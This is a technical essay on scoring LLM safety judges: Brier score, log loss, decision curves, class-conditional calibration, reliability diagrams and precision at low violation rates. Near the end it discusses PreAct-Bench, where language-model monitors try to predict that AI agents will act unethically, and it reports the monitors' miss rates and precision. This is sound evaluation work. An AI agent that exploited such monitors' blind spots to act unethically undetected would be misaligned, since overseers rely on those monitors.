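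The Brier score is twice the average of this loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A violation with score $s$ is a miss at every threshold $t$ above $s$, and integrating the loss, $1-t$, from $s$ to 1 gives $(1-s)^2/2$. A compliant response with score $s$ is a false alarm at every threshold below $s$, and integrating the loss, $t$, from 0 to $s$ gives $s^2/2$. Both results are half the squared error. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, derive the result in this form. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state it without the factor of two, which doesn't change rankings.

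This explains the odd result in the example. For each range of thresholds, the table shows what the original and constant judges flag and how much that range adds to the gap between their Brier scores. It omits the range between 0.005 and 0.00515, where the constant judge does better by a negligible amount.

| Threshold | Relative cost of a miss, $c$ | Original judge flags | Constant judge flags | Brier lead |
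|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | Above 199 | Everything | Everything | None |
| 0.00515 to 0.01 | 99 to 193 | 300 responses | Everything | Original, 0.00002 |
| 0.01 to 0.15 | 5.7 to 99 | 300 responses | Nothing | Original, 0.00073 |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | 1.5 to 5.7 | 100 responses | Nothing | Original, 0.00063 |
| 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.18 to 1.5 | 100 responses | Nothing | Constant, 0.00203 |
| Above 0.85 | Below 0.18 | Nothing | Nothing | None |

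The original judge is the better choice whenever a miss is between about 1.5 and 193 times as bad as a false alarm. The constant judge gets a better Brier score because of thresholds between 0.40 and 0.85, where a miss is at most about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so half its weight goes to cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Only a tenth goes to cases where a miss is more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and only a hundredth to cases where it is more than 99 times as bad.

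For most safety rules, these weights seem wrong. If a flag only sends a response to a human reviewer, a false alarm takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, and $c$ is probably far above 1.5. But a platform that closes accounts automatically might well set $c$ below 1.5 for a minor rule. As the Brier ranking implies, that platform would do better to leave the responses alone than to act on the original judge's scores.

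Accuracy has the same problem in a more extreme form, because it puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the original judge makes 120 errors and is 98.8% accurate, while the constant judge is 99% accurate. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules.

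Miscalibration increases the loss only at thresholds between a group's score and its observed rate, where the original and recalibrated judges make different decisions. These thresholds correspond to $c$ between 0.18 and 1.5 for the high group and between 5.7 and 19 for the middle group. The extra loss over those two ranges accounts for all of the reliability term except a very small contribution from the low group.

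Fissler and colleagues recommend a Murphy diagram, which plots the loss against the threshold. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of these losses, so if one judge's curve is never above another's, no proper scoring rule can rank the first judge lower. The recalibrated judge's curve is never above either of the other two. But the curves of the original and constant judges cross, so a proper scoring rule with different weights can reverse their order.

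### Log loss

Log loss is the usual alternative. It is the average over all responses of $-\ln s$ for a violation and $-\ln(1-s)$ for a compliant response. The original judge scores 0.0483, the recalibrated judge 0.0420 and the constant judge 0.0560, so the original now beats the constant. The difference of 0.0077 is more than twice the standard error of 0.0033, whereas the Brier difference was within the noise.

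Flores and colleagues explain that log loss averages the same $R(t)$ as the Brier score, but with a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$. This spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of $c$, so values of $c$ from 1 to 10 count as much as values from 10 to 100. In the example, the constant judge's lead at thresholds above 0.40 amounts to 0.0053, and the original judge's lead at lower thresholds amounts to 0.0130.

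Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues for log loss on intuitive grounds, using weather forecasts. Suppose an event happens one time in ten, and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 0 while another always gives it one in four. The first is proved wrong every time the event occurs and the second is roughly right, but the first gets the better Brier score, by 1/80. The same happens with an event that occurs once in 1,000 trials and a forecast of one in 400. In general, a constant forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score than any constant forecast that is more than twice the true rate. With 1% violations, a judge that gave every response 0.025 would score 0.0101, slightly worse than the 0.0100 of a judge that gave every response 0.

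Jewson presents this as a conflict with intuition, not a mathematical error, and the conflict can be explained by how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm. A forecast of one in four leads to the wrong decision for people whose threshold for acting lies between 0.10 and 0.25. A forecast of zero does so for people with thresholds below 0.10, who consider a missed event more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That range is narrower, so the Brier score penalizes the zero forecast less. Anyone who finds this absurd is probably thinking of events that are much worse to miss than to predict wrongly, as many safety violations are.

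The drawback of log loss is its sensitivity to scores near zero. If the original judge had scored the low group at 0.0005, about a tenth of the observed rate, its Brier score would have risen by only 0.00002. Its log loss would have risen to 0.0555, almost the same as the constant judge's. A team that relies on low scores to decide what no one will read should know when those scores are that far off. But a single violation with a score of exactly 0 makes log loss infinite. Jewson considers this fair, since no forecaster can be completely certain. With a language model, though, a zero may just be the result of rounding, because a judge that states its confidence in whole percentages has to write 100% for anything above 99.5%. A wrong reference label can have the same effect.

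Evaluators usually avoid infinite log loss by raising very low scores to a floor, but the ranking can then depend on the floor they choose. Suppose the judge's scores for the low group had all been 0. With a floor of 0.001, its log loss would be 0.0525, better than the constant judge's 0.0560. With a floor of 0.000001, it would be 0.0861, much worse. The Brier score would hardly differ from the original 0.01055.

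The thresholds for flagging a violation suggest a less arbitrary floor. If nobody would treat a miss as more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, nobody's threshold would be below 0.001, so a floor of 0.001 discards only differences that don't affect any decision. With a floor chosen this way and published with the result, log loss seems a better single number than the Brier score for a judge whose misses are much worse than its false alarms.

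### Net benefit and decision curves

A team that knows its costs doesn't need to average over thresholds at all. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, counts the violations a judge catches and subtracts its false alarms at their relative cost:

$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{\text{caught violations}}{N} - \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}$$

The factor $t/(1-t)$ equals $1/c$. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, ten false alarms cancel one caught violation. The table multiplies net benefit by 10,000, so each entry is the number of violations caught after deducting one for every $c$ false alarms.

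| Relative cost of a miss, $c$ | Threshold | Original | Recalibrated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 25 | 34 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.0066 | 48 | 48 | 34 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

At $c = 10$, the original judge flags the middle and high groups. It catches 50 violations and raises 250 false alarms, which count as 25, so its net result is $50 - 25 = 25$. The recalibrated judge doesn't flag the middle group, because that group's true rate of 5% is below the 9.1% threshold. It catches 40 violations and raises 60 false alarms, which count as 6, so its net result is $40 - 6 = 34$.

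A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, usually alongside the curves for flagging everything and flagging nothing. The constant judge flags everything when the threshold is below the base rate and nothing when it is above, so it always matches the better of those two policies. If a judge's curve falls below the constant judge's at some threshold, the judge is worse there than a policy that needs no model. This happens to the original judge at $c = 1$.

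Zhu and colleagues show that $R(t) = (1-t)(\bar{y} - \text{NB}(t))$, so net benefit and average loss rank judges identically at any one threshold. A decision curve shows how the ranking changes with costs but doesn't combine the results across them, so if two judges' curves cross, the evaluator has to choose a cost to decide which judge is better.

Even a single point on the curve assumes the same $c$ for everyone. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with cancer surgery, where a young patient might accept an operation at a 10% risk of progression and an older one only at 20%. The harm from an error can also vary within a safety rule. Missing a reply that encourages self-harm is probably worse if the user is a child, so one value of $c$ for all traffic may be too crude.

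### Choosing the weights

An evaluator can average the loss over only the thresholds that correspond to plausible costs, rather than use a single threshold or average evenly over all of them. Flores and colleagues developed this approach, the bounded Brier score, in reply to a 2017 critique by Assel and co-workers, who had argued that the Brier score gives weight to cost ratios no doctor would consider. To compute it, the evaluator chooses a range of thresholds, moves every score outside the range to the nearest edge, takes squared errors as usual and subtracts a constant that is the same for every judge.

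Zhu and colleagues keep all thresholds but weight them with a Beta distribution, an adjustable curve on the interval from 0 to 1. Where most people consider a miss about seven times as bad as a false alarm, they suggest Beta(2, 8) or Beta(3, 15), which both peak at a threshold of 1/8. Beta(2, 8) is wider, so it suits cases where that ratio varies more or the evaluator knows it less well.

The following figures show how much each judge improves on the constant judge. The bounded score uses thresholds from 0.01 to 0.25, which correspond to $c$ between 3 and 99.

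| Measure | Weight on thresholds | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Equal everywhere | −7% | 16% |
| Log loss | Highest near 0 and 1 | 14% | 25% |
| Weighted Brier score, Beta(2, 8) | 86% of it between 0.05 and 0.40 | 21% | 26% |
| Bounded Brier score | Equal from 0.01 to 0.25, none elsewhere | 27% | 32% |

The original judge scores much better when the weights exclude thresholds at which misses matter little. Its gap to the recalibrated judge also shrinks from 23 percentage points to 5, because most of the harm from its miscalibration occurs at thresholds above 0.40. A bounded score can therefore hide a calibration fault that would matter if the seriousness of misses relative to false alarms changed.

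Strict propriety also requires some weight on every threshold. The Beta-weighted score satisfies this, but the bounded one doesn't. If the range stops at 0.25, a judge gets the same result whether it scores a response at 0.40 or 0.85. This doesn't matter for choosing between judges when all decision thresholds are inside the range, but it does matter for estimating how many violations reviewers will find.

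Flexible weights also let an evaluator choose weights that favor a particular judge after seeing the results. A team that uses them should fix the cost range before it tests any judge, and also publish the plain Brier score or log loss.

### A loss for very small probabilities

Squared error treats large and small probabilities very unevenly. If the true probability is $q$, an estimate of $10q$ has a squared error of $81q^2$, while an estimate of $q/10$ has one of only $0.81q^2$. Overestimating by a factor of ten therefore costs 100 times as much as underestimating by the same factor. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a replacement for very rare events called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

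$$B(q\,|\,p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

Here $q$ is the true probability and $p$ the estimate. If a decision threshold $t$ lies between the two, someone who relies on the estimate makes the wrong decision, and $t-q$ is the size of the extra loss. The formula adds up these losses, giving the most weight to thresholds near zero. A higher $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more. The small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is exactly zero, where log loss can become infinite.

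With $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives half the squared error. At $\alpha = 1.5$ and with a negligible shift, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss. At $\alpha = 2$, a tenfold underestimate gives nearly five times the loss of a tenfold overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of $\alpha$ between 1.7 and 2.2 for overseeing the safety of a product, and between 3 and 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks. When averaging over many events, they also multiply each loss by a power of $q$, so that the same relative error counts about equally whether the event's probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

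They built the loss to compare methods for estimating how often a language model produces a particular token on random input, when that probability is too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. Some of these methods return exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which made the measures used by earlier researchers unusable. The tests covered 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, in models with one, two or four layers. At $\alpha = 1.5$, their own method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with a rival method on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, the rival did best because it tends to overestimate, and the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily at that setting. As with the Brier score and log loss, the ranking depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized.

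A safety judge falls outside the conditions in which Parulekar and Liu tested this loss. Even the low group in the example has a violation rate of about 0.5%, roughly 500 times the top of their range. They also compared each estimate with a known probability, whereas an evaluator of a judge has only labels of 0 or 1. The evaluator could use a group's observed violation rate in place of $q$. At $\alpha = 2$, the middle group's score would then be further off than the high group's (0.43 against 0.22), because the middle group's score is three times too high and the high group's is about two times too high. But for $\alpha$ below 2, the multiplier becomes infinite for any group with no observed violations, because its observed rate is zero.

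The observed rates would also be noisy. The middle group's 5% is based on ten violations, so its relative standard error is about 31%. Parulekar and Liu estimated their reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random samples per input distribution, but the rarest tokens still occurred only about four times, with a relative standard error of 48%.

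## What does it mean to be calibrated on violations?

The Brier score averages over all traffic, so a team that worries mainly about missed violations may also want to know whether a judge is calibrated on violations. Researchers use "class-conditional calibration" and similar phrases for three different checks. Two measure how often the judge was right, given its output. The third measures the scores that true violations received. A perfectly calibrated judge can do badly on the third, so it isn't really a check of calibration.

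### Three checks with similar names

The most direct check is ordinary calibration of the violation score. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) uses classwise expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the calibration gaps for each class's score and averages them over the classes. A judge has only two classes, and its score for "compliant" is one minus its score for "violation", so both classes have the same gaps and classwise ECE equals ordinary ECE. For the original judge, both are 0.00665.

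ECE on the class scores can differ a lot from ECE on confidence. Panchenko and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews labelled positive or negative. After they recalibrated it with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single constant, its ECE was 0.019 on confidence but 0.112 on the class scores. The confidence figure was most likely lower because errors in opposite directions for the two labels cancelled out.

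Another check compares the scores of flagged responses with the share of those responses that are violations. For the original judge, these figures are 0.85 and 0.40. Panchenko and colleagues describe a general version, top-label calibration, which groups predictions by verdict as well as by confidence. The average gap is 0.45 for flags and 0.002 for passes, but weighting these gaps by item count gives 0.00665 again, so the two verdicts need separate figures.

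Panchenko and colleagues propose a repair, also called "class-wise calibration", that recalibrates scores separately for each predicted class. On a set of nearly 20 million malicious and harmless program files, using a separate temperature for each verdict cut the classwise error by a third. With isotonic regression, separate recalibration made almost no difference, since a step function can already correct high and low scores differently. Separate temperatures would not fully correct the original judge, because temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5 and the high group's true rate is 0.40.

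The remaining check is the average score on the 100 true violations, which is 0.36 for the original judge and 0.17 for the recalibrated judge. By this measure, recalibration made the judge worse.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference with a framework that Murphy and Winkler published in 1987. A set of forecasts and outcomes can be described by how often each forecast occurs and what outcomes follow it, or by how often each outcome occurs and what forecasts came before it. Calibration belongs to the first description. The second shows how well the forecasts separate the outcomes, which they can do without being calibrated. For example, a judge that scored every violation at 0.02 and every compliant response at 0.01 would separate them perfectly but be uncalibrated.

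### The average score of a true violation

For a calibrated judge, the average score among violations follows from the definition of calibration. Let $p$ be the judge's score and $b$ the base rate. A share $p$ of the responses with score $p$ are violations, and each of those violations has a score of $p$. A response with score $p$ therefore adds $p \times p$, on average, to the total score of the violations. Dividing by the share of responses that are violations gives

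$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{violation}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{b} = \frac{b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)}{b} = b + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{b}$$

The middle step holds because a calibrated judge's scores average $b$ over all responses. The variance of its scores is the resolution term of the Brier score, and this term is 0.00158 for the recalibrated judge. The formula gives $0.01 + 0.158$, or about 0.17, as above.

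The constant judge's scores have no variance, so its average score on violations is the base rate, 0.01. A calibrated judge can average 1 on violations only if it scores every violation 1 and everything else 0. To average 0.5 on violations at this base rate, a calibrated judge would need scores with about three times the variance of the recalibrated judge's.

A low average on violations therefore doesn't mean that a judge's scores are too low. The high group contains 40 violations and 60 compliant responses that the judge can't tell apart, so 0.40 is the right score for all 100. Another 50 violations are in the low group, where the right score is about 0.005. The original judge gets a higher average on violations by scoring the high group at 0.85, but this also gives the 60 compliant responses a score of 0.85.

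Subtracting the average score of the compliant responses from that of the violations doesn't fix this. The difference is 0.34 for the original judge and 0.16 for the recalibrated one. For a calibrated judge, the difference equals $\mathrm{Var}(p)/(b(1-b))$, which is its Brier skill score. The original judge isn't calibrated, and its Brier skill score is −0.07, not 0.34.

The identity also changes how to interpret an ECE computed separately within each true class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* reports much larger errors on the positives when ECE is computed this way. When every response in the sample is a violation, the observed rate in every bin is 1, so ECE is one minus the average score. The recalibrated judge would get 0.83 on violations and 0.008 on compliant responses, although its scores match the observed rates exactly. Even a calibrated model should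 be expected to have a large error on the positives when they are rare and hard to recognise.

### The case for splitting by true class

The split has serious supporters. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, argue that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate probabilities for the rare class. As Prati and Johari summarise their work, this can happen even when calibration looks good overall. Wallace and Dahabreh's answer, which they developed further in 2014, is the stratified Brier score. It is the ordinary Brier score computed once over the positives and once over the negatives:

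$$\text{BS}^{+} = \frac{1}{N_{+}}\sum_{y_i=1}(1-s_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{BS}^{-} = \frac{1}{N_{-}}\sum_{y_i=0}s_i^2$$

Here $N_{+}$ is the number of violations and $N_{-}$ the number of compliant responses. Wallace and Dahabreh based this split on the way evaluators divide accuracy into recall and specificity. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) adopts it for models that detect disease in X-rays, because when the disease is rare, a model that always answers 0 has an excellent Brier score even though its error on the positives is 1, the worst possible. The study also proposes adding the two errors to get a "balanced" Brier score.

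| Judge | Error on violations | Error on compliant responses | Balanced Brier score | Ordinary Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.576 | 0.0048 | 0.581 | 0.0105 |
| Recalibrated | 0.729 | 0.0010 | 0.730 | 0.0083 |
| Constant, 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.0099 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The split penalizes a judge that always answers 0, as supporters of the split say it should. It also penalizes a judge that always answers the overall violation rate, even though that judge's ECE is perfect.

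The two errors have another advantage, which Prati and Johari prove. They call a measure skew-invariant if it stays the same when the numbers of violations and compliant responses change by any factors, while the mix of scores within each class stays the same. The ordinary Brier score is a mixture of the two errors, weighted by the base rate:

$$\text{BS} = b\,\text{BS}^{+} + (1-b)\,\text{BS}^{-}$$

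Copying every violation ten times changes the base rate $b$ but not the two average errors, so any measure that depends only on those errors is skew-invariant. The converse holds among measures that depend only on the base rate and the two errors. Copying responses can move the base rate to any value between 0 and 1 without changing the errors, so a skew-invariant measure of this type can't depend on the base rate.

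This is useful because test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations than live traffic does. If the distribution of scores within each class is the same in the test set and live traffic, an evaluator can measure the two errors on a balanced set and calculate the Brier score at any base rate. For example, if the base rate rose from 1% to above about 1.2% and the constant judge still scored everything 0.01, the original judge would have a better Brier score than the constant judge. The calculation fails if live traffic contains different kinds of violations, such as a new style of evasion that the judge scores low.

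Calibration doesn't carry over in the same way. Suppose a balanced test set contained the 100 violations and 100 randomly chosen compliant responses. The high group would contain 40 violations and, on average, less than one compliant response, so a score of 0.85 would look too low. On live traffic, the same score is more than double what it should be. The two errors would be about the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them whether the scores are too high or too low.

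### The forecaster's dilemma

The error on violations is misleading when used alone. Recalibration raises it from 0.576 to 0.729, and a judge that flags everything with complete certainty gets a perfect 0.

Lerch and colleagues call the general problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people evaluate forecasts only after a disaster has happened, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. One of their examples is a group of Italian seismologists who were sentenced to six years in prison for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and later acquitted. A review of a safety judge that covers only known incidents has the same flaw, because it leaves out the harmless responses that looked just like those incidents.

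A simulation illustrates the dilemma. Each observation is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean varies from case to case. One forecaster knows the mean in each case, and another knows only the overall distribution. A third, the "extremist", knows the mean but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
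| Knows the mean | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Knows the overall distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall and the best on the extreme cases. The same reversal occurs when the forecasters give full probability distributions and the evaluator uses scoring rules that are proper on the complete data. It disappears when the outcomes are highly predictable. For example, a good judge of a rule against printing one particular phrase would give scores that are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so it would be calibrated and also have a low error on violations. These two goals conflict most for rules that leave a lot of room for doubt.

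The reason is that weighting a proper score by the outcome makes it improper. Lerch and colleagues take this result from a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan. It says that the best forecast under such weights is the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled. With only two outcomes, the proof is short. Suppose errors on violations have weight $w_1$ and errors on compliant responses have weight $w_0$. A response with true probability $q$ and score $s$ then has an expected loss of

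$$w_1\,q(1-s)^2 + w_0\,(1-q)s^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives the score with the lowest expected loss:

$$s^{*} = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}$$

If the weights are equal, this equals $q$, so the best score is the true probability. If only violations count, $w_0$ is zero and the best score is 1, however unlikely a violation is.

The balanced Brier score has the same problem in a milder form. It weights each class by the inverse of its share, so at a base rate of 1% an error on a violation counts 99 times as much as an error on a compliant response. The best score for a judge to give would be 0.985 instead of 0.40 for the high group, 0.84 instead of 0.05 for the middle group, and 0.34 instead of 0.005 for the low group. Those scores would be correct if half the responses were violations, but here they would add up to more than 3,500 violations when there are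 100. This is also why a judge that always answers 0.5 gets a better balanced score than either the original or the recalibrated judge.

Developers choose between models, prompts and training methods by comparing results, so a measure that favours overstated scores will lead them to choose judges that overstate, even without any deliberate attempt to exploit the measure. The risk is greater when the measure is also the training objective, and *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* suggests using the balanced score this way.

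A model can underestimate the rare class. For example, more than 10% of the responses it scores at 0.10 may be violations. But a high error on violations doesn't establish this, because a calibrated judge that separates the classes poorly also has a high error on them. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to group responses by score and compare the scores with the actual violation rate in each group.

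### What the two errors are good for

The two errors are still useful despite these problems. If a judge gives only scores of 0 and 1, its error on violations is the miss rate and its error on compliant responses is the false-alarm rate. With scores in between, the errors are graded versions of those rates that reflect how far each score was from the outcome. Prati and Johari acknowledge that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has nonzero errors. They recommend reading the pair as class-conditional squared errors and warn against confusing skew invariance with propriety. The pair is informative if it is labelled that way and both figures are always reported together, since a judge that always answers 1 has zero error on violations but the largest possible error on compliant responses.

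The two errors don't rank two judges when each judge does better on one of them, as the original and recalibrated judges do. Ranking the judges then requires weighting the errors, and the weighted score is proper only if the weights equal the two classes' shares of the traffic, in which case it is the ordinary Brier score.

A team that wants more emphasis on violations can move the threshold instead of changing the scores. Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, prove that with correct probabilities, flagging everything above the base rate maximizes the average of recall and the share of negatives that pass. In the example, the recalibrated judge would flag the middle and high groups, which score above the base rate of 0.01. It would catch half the violations and flag 2.5% of the compliant responses, and its scores would still be correct. At this base rate, the rule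 amounts to treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

An evaluation can also emphasize a range of scores. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) splits squared error into parts, each covering one range. For a judge, each part is a bounded Brier score, and the amount subtracted for each response is the squared error of the range's edge closer to the true outcome. The parts add up to the full Brier score, and no judge can improve its expected result on any part by misstating its probabilities. The table shows the total squared error over all 10,000 responses.

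| Region of scores | Original | Recalibrated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 18.0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 49.5 | 47.0 | 56.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 44.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| All | 105.5 | 83.2 | 99.0 |

The original judge does better than the constant judge in the two lower regions and much worse above 0.5. That top region accounts for 19 of the 22 units by which it trails the recalibrated judge. The 25 units for the other two judges come from the 100 violations, none of which they score above 0.5. The table therefore shows that the fault is in the high scores, without rewarding a judge for exaggerating them.

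Comparing judges only on high-scoring responses is riskier. Taggart imagines a weather agency that compares two forecasting systems only on hours when at least one predicts 20 mm of rain or more. Raising or lowering a forecast can then change which hours count. Similarly, if developers lowered a judge's scores for doubtful flags from 0.55 to 0.49, the judge would look better calibrated among its flags, because those cases would no longer be flags. Lerch and colleagues consider it sound to group cases by forecast when checking calibration, and for one fixed judge it is. A comparison between judges should use the same responses for both.

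Concentrating on a region also does not make differences easier to detect. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, tests based on properly weighted scores were no better at identifying the correct forecast than a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score, and for rare extremes they were much worse. A team with few labelled violations should probably use a regional score to locate a fault and an unweighted score to test whether one judge is better than another.

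### Drawing a reliability diagram for the high scores

A reliability diagram plots the observed violation rate against the judge's score. Scores are calibrated where the points fall on the diagonal and overconfident where they fall below it. With the usual linear axes and equal-count bins, nearly all the points for a safety judge land in the bottom left corner, and a single bin may cover all the scores that lead to flags.

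The evaluator should bin responses by score and choose the bin edges before looking at the labels. Any threshold that triggers an action should be an edge, so that flagged and passed responses never share a bin. If the data allow it, the evaluator should use at least two bins above the main threshold, because overestimates and underestimates among flagged responses can cancel within a single bin. The diagram should plot each point at the average score of the responses in its bin, not at the bin's midpoint, and show the number of responses and violations next to it.

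Each point also needs an interval for the observed rate. The Wilson interval is a reasonable choice because it works better than the simple normal approximation when violations are few. For the original judge, with a label for every response, the 95% intervals are as follows:

| Group | Score | Observed rate | 95% interval | Score divided by observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.52% | 0.39% to 0.68% | 0.97 |
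| Middle | 15% | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% | 3.0 |
| High | 85% | 40% | 31% to 50% | 2.1 |

The intervals for the middle and high groups don't include their scores, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Finer bins would have wider intervals. Splitting the 100 flags into two bins of 50, with 20 violations each, would give each bin an interval of about 28% to 54%.

An isotonic curve doesn't require choosing bins, but it cannot fall. Prati and Johari point out that if the true violation rate falls as the score increases, the curve will hide part of that error. Plotting the binned points on top of the curve can help the reader notice it.

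Using logarithmic scales on both axes, for example from 0.001 to 1, spreads out the low and middle scores. The diagonal stays straight, and a point's distance from it shows the ratio between score and rate. On linear axes, the high group's gap of 45 percentage points looks much larger than the middle group's 10, but on logarithmic axes the middle group is further from the diagonal, with a ratio of 3.0 against 2.1. The ratio is more useful for predicting how much reviewer time false alarms in the middle group will take, while the difference matters more when deciding whether to block the high group automatically.

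Logarithmic axes also squeeze the range from 0.5 to 1 into a tenth of the width, where an automatic system makes its most confident decisions. The evaluator can solve this by drawing two panels, a logarithmic one for all scores and a linear one for scores above the flagging threshold. A bin with no violations has no position on the logarithmic panel, because zero has no logarithm. Leaving the bin out would make it look as if the judge gave no scores in that range. The evaluator can instead mark the upper end of the bin's interval, which is about 1.9% for a bin of 200 responses, and add an arrow pointing down.

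## What do precision and recall show at the real violation rate?

A team that acts on a judge's flags needs to know the judge's recall (the share of violations it catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). When live traffic has a different base rate from the test set, precision does not carry over, and recall does only if live violations are as hard for the judge to recognise as those in the test set.

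### Precision at different base rates

Take $N$ responses with base rate $b$, and a judge with recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$. The judge flags $rbN$ of the $bN$ violations and $f(1-b)N$ of the compliant responses. Precision is the share of these flags that are violations:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With a cut-off at 0.5, the original judge flags 40 of 100 violations and 60 of 9,900 compliant responses, so $r$ is 0.40 and $f$ is 0.00606. With a cut-off at 0.1, it also flags the middle group, which raises recall to 0.50 and the false-alarm rate to 0.0253. If those rates stay the same while the base rate changes, the formula gives the following precision:

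| Base rate | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| 8% | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 1.9% |

On a balanced test set, the two cut-offs have almost the same precision, and the lower one catches more violations. But when only 1% of cases are violations, five out of six flags at the lower cut-off are false alarms.

Odds make the pattern easier to see. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, and dividing precision by one minus precision gives

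$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

The ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, $r/f$, is 66 at the 0.5 cut-off. When violations are rare, a tenfold drop in the base rate also reduces the odds that a flag is right about tenfold. To keep 90% precision at a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 0.40, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 22,500 compliant responses.

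A small balanced set can't measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.6%. With 100 compliant responses, the original judge would raise 0.6 false alarms on average, and a judge with twice that rate would raise 1.2. An evaluator could hardly tell the two judges apart, yet at a base rate of 1%, the original would have a precision of 40% and the other 25%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this arithmetic to language models that monitor AI agents. Each monitor reads the early steps of a task, before any openly unethical step, and predicts whether the agent will go on to act unethically. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and passes 90% of the good ones would have a precision of 44% at a base rate of 8%, and a precision of 8% at a base rate of 1%.

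At the 8% base rate, none of the seven models in the benchmark's precision table had both a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical cases, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31%. Its precision probably means it raised no false alarms among roughly 500 ethical cases, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, its precision would fall to 54% if the base rate were 1%. The 8% figure is the approximate share of user queries that are malicious, used as a stand-in for how often models misbehave, and the researchers acknowledge that the actual rate may differ.

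### The areas under the two curves

Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate all depend on the cut-off, so evaluators often plot them over every possible cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant response, with ties counting as half. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. It is usually summarized by average precision, which is the average of the precision at each cut-off, weighted by the recall gained there.

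For the original judge at a 1% base rate, flagging only the high group gives a recall of 0.40 at a precision of 0.40. Flagging the middle group as well adds 0.10 of recall and lowers precision to 0.167. Flagging everything adds the remaining 0.50 and lowers precision to 0.01. Multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that step and summing gives an average precision of $0.160 + 0.017 + 0.005 = 0.18$.

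| Base rate | ROC area | Average precision | Average precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 8% | 0.74 | 0.44 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.027 | 27 |

The ROC area doesn't depend on the violation rate, because it measures only how well the judge ranks violations above compliant responses. Average precision falls as violations become rarer, so a figure from a balanced set is a poor guide to performance on live traffic.

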